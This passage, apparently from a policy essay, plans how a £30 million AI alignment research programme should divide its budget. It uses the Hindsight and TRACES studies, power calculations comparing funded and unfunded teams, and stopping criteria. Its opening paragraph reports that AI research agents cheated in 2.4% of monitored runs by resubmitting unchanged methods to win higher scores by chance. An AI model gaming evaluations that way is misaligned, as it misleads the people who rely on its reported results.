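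As research gets cheaper, checking it also becomes a larger share of the total cost. Chen and colleagues used AI to monitor 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. At one run per working day, a person would need about seven years to check them all.

The £30 million split should therefore change. AI agents can do much of the work on known attacks, so that budget falls to £1 million, mainly for finding new kinds of attack. The budget for research on how alignment training generalizes funds one fewer team. The £3 million saved would pay for about five full-time researchers for four years, at a full cost of £150,000 a year each, to check the most important results. The theory budget stays the same, but its grants should favor people who can choose good definitions and test whether assumptions hold.

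| Use | Form of funding | Without AI researchers | With AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | Studentships and small grants | £6m | £6m |
| Interpretability | Shared models and a contest | £4m | £4m |
| Science of evaluation | Open call with an outside panel | £7m | £7m |
| Resistance to attack | Short contracts | £3m | £1m |
| How alignment training generalizes | Teams chosen by a programme manager | £7m | £6m |
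| Independent checking | Full-time researchers | – | £3m |
| Open topics | Grants on any alignment question | £2m | £2m |
| Measuring the effect | Contract with outside evaluators | £1m | £1m |

The evaluation budget also stays the same because agents need good metrics to aim at, and people still have to decide what those metrics should measure. If agents become good at open-ended research too, the institute should spend less on salaries and more on using AI and checking its work. The institute could decide this at a review after 18 months.

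### Why two histories of research disagreed

In the 1960s, two American agencies tried to find out which research had proved useful. The Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, found almost no contribution from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge without a particular use in mind. The National Science Foundation's study, TRACES, found that such research was the main source of innovation.

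According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other military systems with the older equipment they replaced. They looked for new ideas that accounted for the differences and traced each one back, but no further than the end of the Second World War. They found 710 such "events". About 91% were technology and 9% science, and only two, or 0.3%, came from undirected science.

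The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined the history of five innovations with civilian uses, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, going as far back as the 1850s. Its researchers classed about 70% of the important events as undirected research, much of it from 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

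The different time windows explain part of the disagreement. In TRACES, 70 of every 100 events were undirected research, and about 70% of that research was complete 20 years before the innovation. A study that covered only those last 20 years would therefore have included about 21 of the 70 undirected events. Even if it had included all 30 of the other events, undirected research would still have made up 21 of 51, or about 41%. The shorter window alone therefore cannot reduce the share to near 0.3%.

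The studies' starting points must have affected their results too. Hindsight counted only what was new since the previous system, so it gave no credit for physics that both systems used. TRACES chose fairly new kinds of product, which probably drew more on recent science. Hindsight also gave every event equal weight, so an idea behind the transistor counted no more than a minor improvement to a component. The researchers classified events differently as well, and each agency's study favored the kind of research the agency paid for.

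Project Hindsight still supports publishing an agenda. In more than 85% of the technology events it studied, people working on an application had defined the problem before researchers solved it. The Defense Department warned against reading the study as dismissing basic science.

The most useful lesson for an alignment programme is that research can take many years to be used. Hindsight found that even basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to appear in a weapon. If the institute judges every area by what companies are using after four years, it will conclude that work on resistance to attack succeeded and that theory was a waste.

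Both studies also started with successes and traced them back to earlier research, so neither could show how much similar research had failed to produce any. An institute should instead start with everyone on its shortlist and track their work from then on.

### Comparing funded and unfunded teams

The Alignment Project's first round created a natural comparison between the 60 teams it funded and the 41 it shortlisted but turned down. Evaluators could follow both groups for four years and compare their work. The main difficulty is the small number of teams. Suppose the evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The smallest difference they can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is

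(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With a difference of 0.57, the average funded team would do better than about 72% of the unfunded ones. If the number of good papers per team had a standard deviation of two, a grant would have to add more than one good paper for the evaluators to expect to detect its effect. Because only large effects would show, finding no significant difference would not mean that the grants had failed.

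A difference between funded and unfunded teams could also mislead, because the panel tried to choose the better teams, and those teams might have done better even without the money. Comparing teams with similar scores and past records would help, but the panel may have noticed strengths that the records don't show. The comparison could also understate the programme's effect. The AI Security Institute helped every shortlisted team improve its plan and budget, and some unfunded teams may have used that help to win money elsewhere.

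Following up the unfunded teams also helps an institute estimate how many funded projects would have happened without its grants. If 14 of the 41 unfunded teams carried out much the same project with other money, perhaps a third of the funded projects would also have happened anyway. With so few teams, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, but even that range would be better evidence than applicants' promises. Unfunded teams have no obligation to report to the institute, so it should ask for their consent when they apply and pay them for reporting. At £2,000 per team, this would cost £82,000.

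A partial lottery, like the one UK Research and Innovation planned for computing time, would make the comparison between funded and unfunded proposals fairer. If the panel drew lots only among proposals it could not confidently rank, the winners and losers should be alike on average, including in ways the panel cannot see. A draw is probably also a fairer way to settle close cases than the panel's instinct, though ministers may dislike it.

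The £30 million programme would make 52 awards in theory, interpretability and evaluation, not counting studentships. If a lottery decided half of these awards and had as many losers as winners, evaluators could compare 26 funded teams with 26 unfunded ones. The smallest difference they could detect would be 0.78 standard deviations. If the teams' past records explained half of the variation in their results, adjusting for those records would reduce this to 0.55. A grant of £50,000 will have a different effect from one of £500,000, so the average effect would be hard to interpret. Several institutes could pool their lotteries, and having four times as many teams would halve the smallest detectable difference.

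### What to measure and when to stop

Papers are easy to count, but AI has made them easy to produce, so the number of papers is now an even weaker measure of quality. Expert ratings are better, though inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

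Inconsistent ratings further weaken a small study. If half of the variation in ratings is noise, the funded and unfunded teams would have to differ by about 0.80 standard deviations in true quality, rather than 0.57, for evaluators to detect the difference reliably. Averaging four independent ratings per team reduces the required difference to 0.63. At £500 per rating, four ratings for each of 101 teams would cost about £200,000. The raters should not know which teams won grants.

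The evaluators should also ask whether another group has repeated the result and whether a company or an institute has changed its practices because of it. A negative result should receive full credit if it stopped someone from relying on a bad method. Because the research areas move at different speeds, each needs its own signs of success and failure, agreed before the first award.

| Area | Encouraging sign by the third year | Reason to stop or shrink it |
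|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | Other researchers build on a definition, a proof or an impossibility result | Results depend on assumptions that experiments have contradicted |
| Interpretability | Methods find hidden flaws with few false alarms | No method does better than questioning the model |
| Science of evaluation | An institute or company replaces a test because of the work | New safety scores still mostly follow capability |
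| Resistance to attack | Defenses survive attackers who know how they work | Companies or AI agents find the same weaknesses just as quickly |
| How alignment training generalizes | Findings hold on larger models from other developers | Findings repeatedly fail on larger models |

The institute would have reason to stop the whole programme if most unfunded teams went ahead with their projects anyway, or if it no longer had anyone who could judge the work. A statistically insignificant difference between funded and unfunded teams should not end the programme, because a study this small could easily miss a worthwhile effect.

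People who did not choose the projects should decide whether to stop funding an area, since the officials who chose them will be reluctant to admit that they backed the wrong one. If funding stops, the programme should make no new awards in that area and move its unspent money elsewhere, while students already working there finish their degrees.
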